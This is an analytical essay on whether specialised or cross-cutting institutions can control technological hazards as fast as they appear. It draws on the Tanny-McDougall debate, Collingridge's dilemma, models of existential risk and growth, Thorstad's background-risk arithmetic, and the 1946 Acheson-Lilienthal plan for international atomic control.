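# Can cross-cutting expertise keep pace with new technological risks?

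## The claim that new hazards outrun the experts who manage them

Modern states manage technological hazards largely one at a time. A hazard is a technology, substance or capability that could cause serious harm, and most of the well-known ones have their own agency, treaty or professional community, such as inspectors for nuclear reactors, toxicologists for chemicals and biosafety committees for dangerous microbes. Some writers argue that science and engineering produce new hazards faster than specialists can bring them under control, and that governments should therefore oversee discovery and invention as a whole. Others reply that nobody knows how to do this, and that people have learned most of what they know about controlling dangerous technology by working on particular cases. The disagreement matters most for existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent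 loss of humanity's prospects, because nobody can learn from such a mistake afterwards.

### The assembly-line argument

Phil Tanny, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good), made the pessimistic case with a thought experiment. A worker at the end of an assembly line in an Amazon warehouse handles packages that arrive faster and faster. The worker copes for a while through effort and ingenuity. But if the line keeps accelerating and human ability has a limit, the packages will eventually overwhelm anyone, and the only remedy left is to slow the line. The line stands for the growth of knowledge, and the packages stand for nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, AI and whatever comes after them. Tanny complains that experts study the individual technologies and ignore the growth of knowledge that produces them.

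*Our Relationship With Knowledge*, a longer essay by Tanny, gives the reasoning behind the picture. Tanny compares the pursuit of knowledge to eating as much as possible, which made sense when food was scarce but causes disease where it is plentiful. Tanny thinks the pursuit of knowledge has passed a similar turning point. Older technologies left room for error. The armies of the Second World War used conventional explosives without restraint, and civilisation survived because the explosives were too weak to end it. Nuclear weapons removed that margin, since governments must now manage them successfully every day for as long as they exist. Tanny would continue science but make cost-benefit judgements about what to learn, which would sometimes mean "saying no to some new knowledge".

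The argument needs three premises, and each requires its own support:

- New hazards arrive at a rising rate.
- The capacity to control them grows more slowly.
- One failure can undo every success.

Tanny argues that new hazards appear at a rising rate because each discovery speeds up the next. The argument assumes that the dangerous share of discoveries does not shrink as the total grows, and Tanny offers no count of hazards to show it. New knowledge also removes dangers, as vaccines do. Whether technology is accelerating at all is an empirical question, and much of the evidence now concerns AI.

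Tanny argues that capacity grows slowly because human maturity develops at a "glacial pace". Legal scholars have a more concrete version of this argument. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technology is speeding up while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, regulation is rigid and courts are slow. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules. Governments can't make people wiser by passing a law, but they can speed up institutions by hiring inspectors and simplifying procedures. Marchant's diagnosis leaves room for that remedy, which the warehouse analogy obscures.

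The premise about a single failure holds only for existential hazards. If a regulator misjudges a solvent, people may fall ill, but the regulator can still ban it. Increasingly frequent hazards of this kind would be harmful but survivable. When several existential hazards persist at once, however, even a small, constant yearly chance of failure adds up over time, whether or not new hazards appear faster. The argument therefore depends more on this premise than the image of a speeding line suggests, and simple mathematical models can show how much more.

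Tanny debated the point in 2022 with Callum McDougall, the main designer of an introductory course on existential risk. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* (Nandini Shiralkar and Callum McDougall, 2022) describes a course that spent weeks two to five mainly on particular risks, including nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, before turning to forecasting, decision-making and rival frameworks. Tanny objected that solving one problem makes no difference if another then destroys us. McDougall agreed that attention to single risks can obscure the larger picture, but doubted that anyone had found general interventions as promising as direct work on neglected risks. McDougall added that people learn which strategies work, such as regulation, slower research or public education, only by trying them on actual risks. McDougall also suggested, while calling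 the idea speculative, that solving one risk might reduce others, and gave the example of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Tanny replied that work on particular risks was welcome, but that it was a mistake to do almost nothing else.

McDougall's point about learning is the stronger objection to the warehouse analogy. If methods carry over from one hazard to the next, people's capacity to manage hazards grows as they handle more of them, much as a warehouse worker's capacity would grow after building a sorting machine. It may not grow fast enough, but we can test the premise against history by checking whether the institutions that governments built for one hazard helped with the next.

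Tanny also asked how well-meaning experts would impose their plans on Russia, North Korea or terrorist groups. This is a fair question, and it applies even more to the proposal to slow the whole line, since far more people would have to comply. Readers who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Our relationship with knowledge* raised this difficulty and several more. They argued that if careful researchers hold back, others will make the discovery anyway, that past attempts to suppress supposedly harmful knowledge did great damage, and that it is hard to avoid a discovery without knowing beforehand what it would be.

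### Knowing across fields and having the power to stop something

The debate conflates three things that institutions might do. *Specialised management* controls one hazard at a time, through experts and rules devoted to it. *Cross-cutting expertise* is knowledge of several fields, used to compare or connect their hazards. *Process-level oversight* is authority over the research, materials or pace of development that gives rise to hazards. Tanny's slower assembly line would be a very ambitious form of process-level oversight.

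The case for cross-cutting expertise does not depend on new hazards appearing ever faster. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk to an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam, contrasts two approaches to risk. In the "simple" approach, researchers rank hazards and treat each as nearly independent. The "complex" approach also studies vulnerability and exposure. For a person with a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room is the exposure. The speaker imagined a deadly pandemic that spreads through international trade, leading governments to cut transport, which combines with climate change to cause famine. Specialists in disease, trade and climate might each judge their own part survivable and miss the collapse that the parts produce together. The speaker conceded that it is debatable whether anyone has developed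 successful tools for analysing such systems, and that the approach makes it harder to set priorities.

Even a perfect analysis of this kind would not stop a hazard on its own. An advisory office that studies every technology and reports to a parliament has broad knowledge but cannot forbid anything. A pesticide regulator may know little outside its subject but can still take a product off the market quickly. A research funder can suspend a line of experiments by withholding money, even if its staff don't understand how the danger compares with dangers elsewhere. Breadth of knowledge and the power to forbid are independent, so creating a body of generalists does not by itself answer Tanny's argument.

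An authority with broad powers also needs to know what to target. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, reports that Maas is sceptical about banning AI techniques, because they either serve both beneficial and harmful ends or are not clearly linked to identifiable harms. Bans on particular uses have historically worked better, but their drafters must first specify the harm they want to prevent. An authority that acts before anyone has built a product will often be unable to do so.

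### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) reconstructs his reasoning. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must still be able to change it. Early in a technology's life, people can change it but don't know enough about its effects, and by the time they do, change has become slow and costly. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people designed and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are plain, but the car is entrenched, meaning that other technologies have come to depend on it and would have to change too.

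Collingridge's dilemma differs from the complaint that law is slow. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses it alongside the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Tanny's argument concerns the pacing problem, whereas Collingridge's dilemma would arise even for a single technology in a world where change was not accelerating. If new technologies arrived more slowly, specialists would have more time for each hazard, but waiting would not reveal harms that appear only once millions of people use a technology.

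*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not consider control hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), found that scholars often cite his dilemma but seldom engage with the remedies he proposed. Collingridge thought efforts to improve prediction would fail, so he recommended "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. That means keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and managing a technology's entrenchment before it becomes hard to reverse.

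Croy objects that corrigibility costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a planner must estimate how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said could not be predicted. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy responds by treating ignorance as a matter of degree. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than their predecessors could about the car in 1908. This seems right, and it preserves much of Collingridge's advice for ordinary technologies. It helps less with existential hazards, because people can correct a mistake only if some of them survive it.

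In such cases, the remaining option is to protect the ability to act at all. Barnett (2026) applied this idea to AI in *The Closing Window*. The spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could each leave governments unable to restrain development, even if they later decided they should. Because nobody may recognise the point of no return, Barnett recommended taking relatively cheap measures now to keep restraint possible.

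### Knowledge conditions and control conditions

Collingridge tied both knowledge and control to a technology's age. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated them as conditions that can vary separately. Knowledge conditions concern whether people understand a risk, its causes and the likely effects of intervening. Control conditions concern whether anyone can intervene, which takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Under this distinction, a new technology can pose risks that people already understand. An unfamiliar engine, for example, still emits familiar pollutants whose effects chemists know. Parson sorted several decades of experience into six loose types, and found that societies have managed three of them fairly well and had more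 trouble with the rest.

| Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge conditions | Control conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managed better* | | | |
| Familiar mechanism, whether or not the technology is new | Vehicle exhaust, industrial pollutants | Good: known flows of material and energy | Contested at first, then stronger |
| Precaution embedded in the system | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Weak: rare failures with complex causes | Strong: competent operators, layers of safeguards |
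| Risk from research itself | Early gene splicing, particle colliders | Very weak: experts disagree whether the risk is real | Very strong: public funding, small research communities |
| *Managed worse* | | | |
| Newly identified mechanism of harm | Photochemical smog, damage to the ozone layer | Late and disputed | Weak: products already in wide use |
| Harm that depends on people's reactions | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Weak until use spreads | Weak: dispersed users, conflicts with personal liberty |
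| Loosely defined technology | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI | Weak: many different mechanisms under one name | Weak: rules miss their target or are easy to evade |

Collingridge saw nuclear power as the technology that showed the dilemma most strongly, yet Parson counts it among the successes. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that no deaths are projected. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident, and Parson uses an estimate of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. Engineers could not calculate every path to a nuclear accident, so they compensated with redundant safeguards at a small number of sites. Parson cautions, however, that a few decades with a low death toll cannot prove that anyone has mastered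 the risk of a very rare catastrophe, and that waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain less well controlled.

This record contradicts the unqualified claim that control must fall ever further behind. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments made them clean up, but the rules did catch up. Parson counts such a delayed response as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage occurs in the meantime. Where such damage is possible, the pessimist's premise about a single failure still applies. Parson also expects the harder types of risk to become more common, because human activity is pressing against planetary limits and because broad capabilities such as genome editing and AI have so many uses. Parson therefore proposes intervening earlier, in some areas by restricting research itself, under rules that regulators can later tighten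 or relax. Parson acknowledges a drawback, which is that this would shift some authority from elected bodies to technical ones. The proposal is a form of process-level oversight, but it rests on a much more hopeful reading of the past than Tanny's.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

Whether experts keep pace depends on what one measures. The simplest measure is *control lag*, the time between the first credible warning of a hazard and the first binding rule against it. A European study of neglected warnings recommends shortening the delay between warning and action, according to a 2013 summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. But control lag excludes the time before the first warning, so a hazard that goes unnoticed for fifty years and is then quickly banned has a short control lag. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in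 robots and other physical machines, distinguishes when a technology comes into use, when its effects become visible, and when institutions respond. This separates a long delay in noticing the effects, which is a failure of knowledge, from a long delay in responding to them, which is usually a failure of control.

A second measure is the *backlog*, the number of recognised or suspected hazards still waiting for assessment or control, which most closely resembles the pile of packages in Tanny's warehouse. A backlog is easy to misread as a measure of danger. One group of environmental scientists argued that humanity has left the "safe operating space" for synthetic chemicals and other novel materials because industry introduces them faster than anyone can assess them. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities"*, replied that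 this comparison measures a limit of society, whether its screening keeps up, and does not locate the point at which the planet is in danger. Kunnas thought humanity had probably crossed that point too, but the backlog could not establish it.

Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, took the criticism further. A later version of the boundary had set the safe number of incompletely characterised substances at zero. They call this limit unattainable, and also undesirable because people rely so much on such materials. They propose tracking production, accumulation in the environment and effects on ecosystems instead. These indicators come closer to measuring *remaining danger*, the harm or chance of catastrophe that persists after whatever controls exist. The size of the backlog, the speed of regulation and the remaining danger can move in different directions.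 Regulators might clear a thousand minor substances from a backlog while one existential hazard grows, or promptly pass a rule that nobody obeys.

### Four questions for every case

Comparing technologies as different as the hydrogen bomb and a weedkiller requires asking the same questions about each. The main precedent is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The agency gave the specialists who wrote its case studies, on subjects from leaded petrol to nanotechnology, seven common questions to structure their chapters. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that contributors to a first volume, published in 2001, worked from four questions, and that the agency asked them to judge past decisions by the spirit of the times, not by hindsight. That volume's lessons included reducing both "interdisciplinary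 obstacles to learning" and institutional obstacles to action, a pairing that resembles Parson's separation of knowledge from control.

Four questions serve for the cases from nuclear weapons to advanced AI:

1. When did people recognise the hazard?
2. How long did binding control take?
3. Was the body in charge specialised or cross-cutting, and what could it forbid?
4. What resulted?

The answers involve some judgement. A warning counts as credible if it comes with evidence or reasoning that competent contemporaries could check, even if most of them rejected it. A voluntary pause by scientists does not end the control lag, because anyone may ignore it, but it may still reduce the danger, so it belongs under the results. The drawbacks of control, including useful work that a rule prevented, belong there too. The choice of cases also limits the conclusions. Most of the European Environment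 Agency's studies concern correct warnings that governments neglected. The agency also looked for false alarms and reported few. Well-known cases can show how control succeeds or fails, but they are a poor guide to how often each happens.

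## Whether faster technology means more danger: two models

Simple mathematics can test, without historical evidence, Tanny's claims that faster discovery means more danger and that solving one problem is pointless while others remain. Both claims concern how small chances of disaster add up over time. Faster discovery raises the total danger under some conditions and lowers it under others. Solving one problem nearly always helps, though by less than one might hope.

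### Adding up danger over time

The most detailed model of speed and danger comes from an Oxford economist and a former OpenAI employee. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the hazard rate, δ, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. They count only catastrophes that people cause. The probability that civilisation survives until time t is

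S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate against time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this area over the whole future *cumulative risk*. It isn't a probability and can exceed one. A cumulative risk of 0.1 leaves a 90.5% chance of survival, and one of 2 leaves a 13.5% chance.

If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, roughly the figure they adopt for today, civilisation has a 90.5% chance of lasting a century, 37% of lasting a thousand years and about 0.005% of lasting ten thousand. Any constant hazard rate, however small, is eventually fatal, because the area under the hazard curve keeps growing. Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough for the total area to stay finite.

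### Why moving faster can be safer

Suppose next that the hazard rate depends only on the overall level of technology, A. Each level combines dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, with protective ones, such as making vaccines quickly. The risk at any level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends there. If a stage has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and lasts fifty years, society has a 90.5% chance of getting through it. At twice the speed the stage lasts twenty-five years, and the chance rises to 95.1%. The next stage may be worse, but society was going to reach it anyway. In symbols, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress,

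∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

so a higher speed shrinks the risk at every level. If advanced technology eventually makes the world safe enough, acceleration reduces cumulative risk. If it never does, cumulative risk is infinite and a temporary acceleration only changes the date of the catastrophe. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite total finite.

Technological stagnation is fatal in this model because it holds the hazard rate at its present level forever. Going back would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

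However, "in the end" may be a very long time away. A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objected that if danger is low today and growth would raise it to a high peak, stagnation might be better. The formula does not remove this objection for anyone who cares mainly about the next few centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy if long-run survival is impossible anyway.

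### State risk and transition risk

Danger can come from developing a technology as well as from having one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains the distinction, which seems to originate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *state risk* comes from being in some condition and builds up with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, and a standing nuclear arsenal poses the same kind of risk. A *transition risk* comes from moving into a new condition, such as by running an experiment that might go disastrously wrong on the first attempt.

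With transition risk, the effect of speed depends on how much danger rises when more experiments happen at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate, or danger per year, proportional to speed raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, so the total danger stays the same. Similarly, in Russian roulette, pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the odds of surviving a given number of pulls, though stopping early improves the odds of survival. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total danger by about 29%. If ζ is 1.5, it raises the total by about 41%.

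Tanny's warehouse worker, who handles each package less carefully as more arrive, is an example of ζ above 1. Much of the dispute about the assembly line is therefore about the size of ζ, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate.

The revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose state risk is s per year and transition risk is cv² per year, where v is speed and c is a constant. The risk per unit of progress is then s/v + cv, which is smallest when v = √(s/c). This speed is above zero as long as there is some state risk. Going slower than this prolongs exposure to existing dangers, and going faster makes the experiments more dangerous.

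The best speed may still be below the present one. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, took the paper to show that people must "outrun" risk and that slowing down is misguided. A positive best speed rules out stopping for ever, but it doesn't show that today's pace is too slow. 2PM even quotes a passage from the revised paper stating that faster growth increases transition risk when each additional simultaneous experiment adds more danger than the one before.

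Economists using similar tools have reached more cautious conclusions about AI. According to *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, Chad Jones of Stanford University found that people who strongly dislike risk should be very wary of advancing AI for economic gain alone, since even infinite wealth might not justify a chance of extinction. Jones made an exception for AI that lengthens lives, because that benefit is of the same kind as the loss it offsets.

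### How wealth can buy safety

None of this gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that without such a reason, anyone who accelerates technology to reduce risk is acting on "blind hope". The reason they offer is that safety is a luxury, something people buy more of as they grow richer.

In their model, a planner repeatedly decides how much potential consumption to give up for safety, by banning risky processes or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. If x is the share of potential consumption that society keeps, the hazard rate is

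δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

Here δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. Technology therefore makes the world more dangerous unless the planner reacts. The condition β > α means society can always reduce danger by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

A poor society values extra consumption highly, so the planner at first accepts every risky technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have a more valuable future to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after the hypothesis that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. Whether the rate falls fast enough for long-run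 survival depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Survival is possible only if γ exceeds 1, and they cite several macroeconomic studies suggesting that it does.

In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5, and the hazard rate peaks about twenty-five years from now. Civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving the peak and everything after it. They chose some of the parameters to match a hazard rate of 0.1% today and to produce a clear curve, so this is not a forecast. The sacrifice is large, since their formulas imply that consumption eventually grows by 0.8% a year instead of 2%, while the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year.

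*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the trade-off in an earlier version of the model as larger annual risks in exchange for fewer years of risk. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By a rough calculation, it would also raise the risk over the next twenty-five years from about 3.2% to 3.7%, because the peak in risk would arrive sooner. People alive now would bear much of that added risk.

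By the same figures, a ten-year pause at today's hazard rate would add about 0.01 to cumulative risk. The pause would still reduce risk overall if it allowed people to build protections that lowered risk by more than that. This can't happen in the model, because safety improves only when technology and wealth do, but in practice people can also use the time to negotiate treaties or train inspectors.

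In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considered the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for expecting danger to fall, but doubted that it succeeds. Thorstad was criticising a 2020 version, in which consumption drove the danger, and pointed out that people worry more about technologies such as engineered pathogens. The later model avoids this objection by making danger depend directly on technology, but Thorstad's other objections still apply. Work on safety can create new hazards, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Real governments also don't behave like the planner, because each country would prefer others to pay for global safety, and politicians who face frequent elections have little reason to pay for benefits that arrive after they leave office.

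Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy could overturn their result. They add that their argument is not a reason to oppose regulating risky technologies, because growth lowers danger in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner also conceded that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert under some assumptions.

### When safety follows its own calendar

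Trammell and Aschenbrenner also supply a counterexample, and it is the assembly-line argument in mathematical form. Let the hazard rate be δ = A·x. Here x stands for how exposed society remains after its safety policies and tools have done their work, and it falls on a fixed calendar, x = (1+t)^−2, whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as A = (1+t)^k, then

δ = (1+t)^(k−2)

and cumulative risk is 1/(1−k) when k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

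| Pace of technology (k) | Hazard rate at t = 0 | Hazard rate at t = 99 | Cumulative risk | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standing still) | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.006 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 | Infinite | 0 |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters. With k = 1.5, the hazard rate has fallen by nine-tenths at t = 99, but it falls too slowly for the total hazard to stay finite, so catastrophe is eventually certain. People living through this would see the world becoming steadily safer and might conclude that their institutions were keeping up with the risks. Tanny's conclusion can therefore hold even if the danger never rises.

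Halting technological growth, which was fatal in the earlier model, is now the safest course because protection keeps improving without new technology. In the planner's economy, by contrast, technology can grow too slowly for survival. With the simulation's parameters, technology that grew only as the fifth power of time would not make society rich enough, soon enough, to pay for the safety it needs. The results differ because growth pays for safety only in the planner's economy.

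Real institutions fall between these extremes. An agency resembles the fixed calendar if its capacity doesn't depend on the level of danger, for example because its budget is flat or its staff can assess only a certain number of substances a year. A treaty that members review every five years and a law delayed by a crowded legislative schedule have the same weakness. None of these automatically does more if the flow of hazards doubles.

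Other institutions respond to the flow. A licensing body that charges applicants can hire more inspectors when applications increase. Requiring approval before anyone runs a reactor or sells a drug goes further, because a shortage of inspectors then delays the technology instead of the safety check. In the model's notation, A has to wait for x. Such a rule works only for products its drafters thought to include, and only where people can't evade it.

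Some protections also remain effective as technology speeds up, because many activities share them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for early signs of a pandemic, which reduces the danger from every relevant biological experiment, however many are under way. By contrast, each new laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equations exaggerate the advantage of shared protection, but the example suggests one way a cross-cutting body could keep up with a rising number of hazards when separate specialists could not.

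### Removing one risk out of ten

Tanny's claim about solving one problem at a time needs a different test. If there are ten independent existential risks, each with a 2% chance of striking in any century, the chance of surviving a century is 0.98^10, or 81.7%. Permanently eliminating one risk raises that chance to 0.98^9, or 83.4%.

| Time survived | With ten risks | With nine risks | Gain (percentage points) |
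|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 81.7% | 83.4% | 1.7 |
| 5 centuries | 36.4% | 40.3% | 3.9 |
| 10 centuries | 13.3% | 16.2% | 3.0 |
| 20 centuries | 1.8% | 2.6% | 0.9 |

The gain grows for about five centuries and then fades, because the nine remaining risks eventually destroy civilisation in nearly every case. On average, civilisation completes 5.0 more centuries instead of 4.5.

Eliminating each risk also makes eliminating the next one more valuable. With two risks left, civilisation completes 24 more centuries on average, and with one left it completes 49. Eliminating the ninth risk therefore adds about 25 centuries, whereas eliminating the first added about half a century. Tanny is right that most of the benefit comes only when nearly every risk has gone, but people can't reach that point without eliminating the earlier risks.

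The example assumes that the catastrophes are independent. If all ten would strike in exactly the same centuries, eliminating one would achieve nothing, because the others would strike anyway. Tanny's claim is literally true only in a case like this. But if several risks share a cause, such as war between great powers, removing that cause achieves more than the table shows.

### Background risk and the time of perils

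Thorstad (2023) used similar reasoning in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* to argue that people who assign enormous value to reducing existential risk often ignore *background risk*. This is the danger from everything except the hazard they are working on. For example, preventing a pandemic preserves a long future only if no other catastrophe ends that future.

Thorstad reworked an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. With their highest estimates of biological risk, each year of life saved would cost between $0.125 and $5. Thorstad then set the risk from all sources at 20% a century, which raised the cost to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduced biological risk only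 in the present century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities was about $100.

The result holds because each success in reducing risk adds less time when total risk is high, although a more dangerous world might seem to make such work more urgent. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad showed that if risk is the same in every century, eliminating all of it for one century is worth only one additional century of civilisation. In the example of the ten risks, suppressing one for this century alone would add about nine years on average.

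Thorstad also considered an action that reduces risk from every source in every future century, which is close to what an ideal cross-cutting institution would do. If risk is 20% a century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, is worth about 0.56 of a century, nearly the same as eliminating one of the ten equal risks. By this arithmetic, a generalist body that reduces every danger slightly may achieve no more than specialists who eliminate one.

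Reducing risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. The *time of perils* hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. Thorstad calculated that cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend with one who faces it for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on safety, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do.

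The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Existential risk and the future of humanity* that the present level of danger is unsustainable and so cannot last more than a few centuries. That is a good reason to expect the dangerous period to be short, but the period could end in extinction as easily as in safety. Others hope for political unity or settlements in space. Thorstad replies that several countries each contain over 5% of the world's population, so a world government would care about at most twenty times as many people as their governments do. Colonies on Mars would protect humanity from an asteroid, but not obviously from a hostile AI or an engineered pathogen that could travel there.

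The Kuznets curve offers a more precise mechanism, but it works slowly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate would take more than a thousand years after its peak to fall to 0.1% a century. The chance of survival is still 65%, so a long dangerous period need not be hopeless if the danger keeps falling throughout. Thorstad's calculation instead holds the danger at 20% until it suddenly drops. His conclusion also concerns only whether reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Some measures may still be worthwhile because they protect people alive today.

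Neither author's calculation tracks individual hazards as they arrive and are eliminated, but a small extension of the example can. It starts with ten risks of 2% each, and one new risk arrives each century. If nobody eliminates any, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 5%. If specialists eliminate one a century, the number stays at ten and the chance rises to 13%, but the chance of survival still falls towards zero over longer periods. If they eliminate two a century, none remain after ten centuries. Civilisation has a 33% chance of surviving that long, and the same chance of surviving indefinitely if specialists then stop each new risk as it arrives. If three or four new risks began to arrive each century, eliminating two would no longer be enough, and specialists' capacity would have to grow as the rate of new risks increased.

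## Nuclear weapons: a plan to control the whole industry, and the treaties that followed

The history of nuclear weapons is the closest thing to a test of Tanny's proposal to control the process that produces hazards. In March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its State Department published a plan to put every dangerous part of the atomic industry under one international owner. Negotiations over the plan failed, and governments gradually agreed to separate, narrower treaties instead.

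### A warning before the first bomb

Governments heard a credible warning before the weapon existed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. In a July 1944 memorandum, Bohr predicted an arms race and proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb project and opening talks on international control. Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Bohr thought the meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but Roosevelt was left mainly with the idea that Bohr might be a security risk. Secrecy kept most officials from thinking about the problem until the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

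In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. To prepare an American position, the State Department set up a committee led by Under Secretary Dean Acheson, which gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who chaired the group of consultants, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that built dams and sold electricity. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The other three were a telephone company president, a vice-president of the chemical firm Monsanto and the head of engineering policy at General Electric.

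The five board members worked almost full-time for more than seven weeks, touring the bomb plants and questioning physicists, geologists and engineers. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) say they began far apart and expected only to list options, but agreed on the essentials of a plan within a month. The board was a good example of cross-cutting expertise because it combined physics with experience of running large industries, though it included no diplomat and no specialist on the Soviet Union.

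### Why the board rejected inspection alone

Most people's first idea was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to check compliance. The board also started with this idea but gave it up for several connected reasons.

The peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of the same steps. A reactor that makes heat also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If countries may run such reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors must keep establishing what the owner intends to do with the plutonium for as long as the reactor runs. The board quoted an estimate that one uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, including the whereabouts of scientists and probably of students. The board thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone.

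Recruitment was another difficulty, because few able scientists would want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith. Those who took the job would soon fall behind the people they were watching, and an inspector can't search for a type of factory he has never heard of. Finally, suspicion would encourage cheating, because a government that feared its rival had a secret programme would have a strong reason to start its own.

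Barnard and colleagues still considered inspection vital, but they concluded that it could work only if something else first reduced the number of things to inspect.

### One owner for everything dangerous

The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The board considered an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve with slight alterations, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and quality, and turning these into a weapon. Only the Authority would mine and refine uranium and thorium, run the separation plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and study atomic explosives.

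Everything else would stay in national or private hands under licence. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers, universities could run small research reactors, and countries could eventually build certain power stations using fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority's staff would visit these sites partly to give engineering advice, and the board expected them to learn more that way than from formal inspections.

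The scheme depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful for bombs only to someone who already has uranium. The board admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if people could extract atomic energy from clay or iron, a possibility that Nick Bostrom later turned into a thought experiment called "easy nukes".

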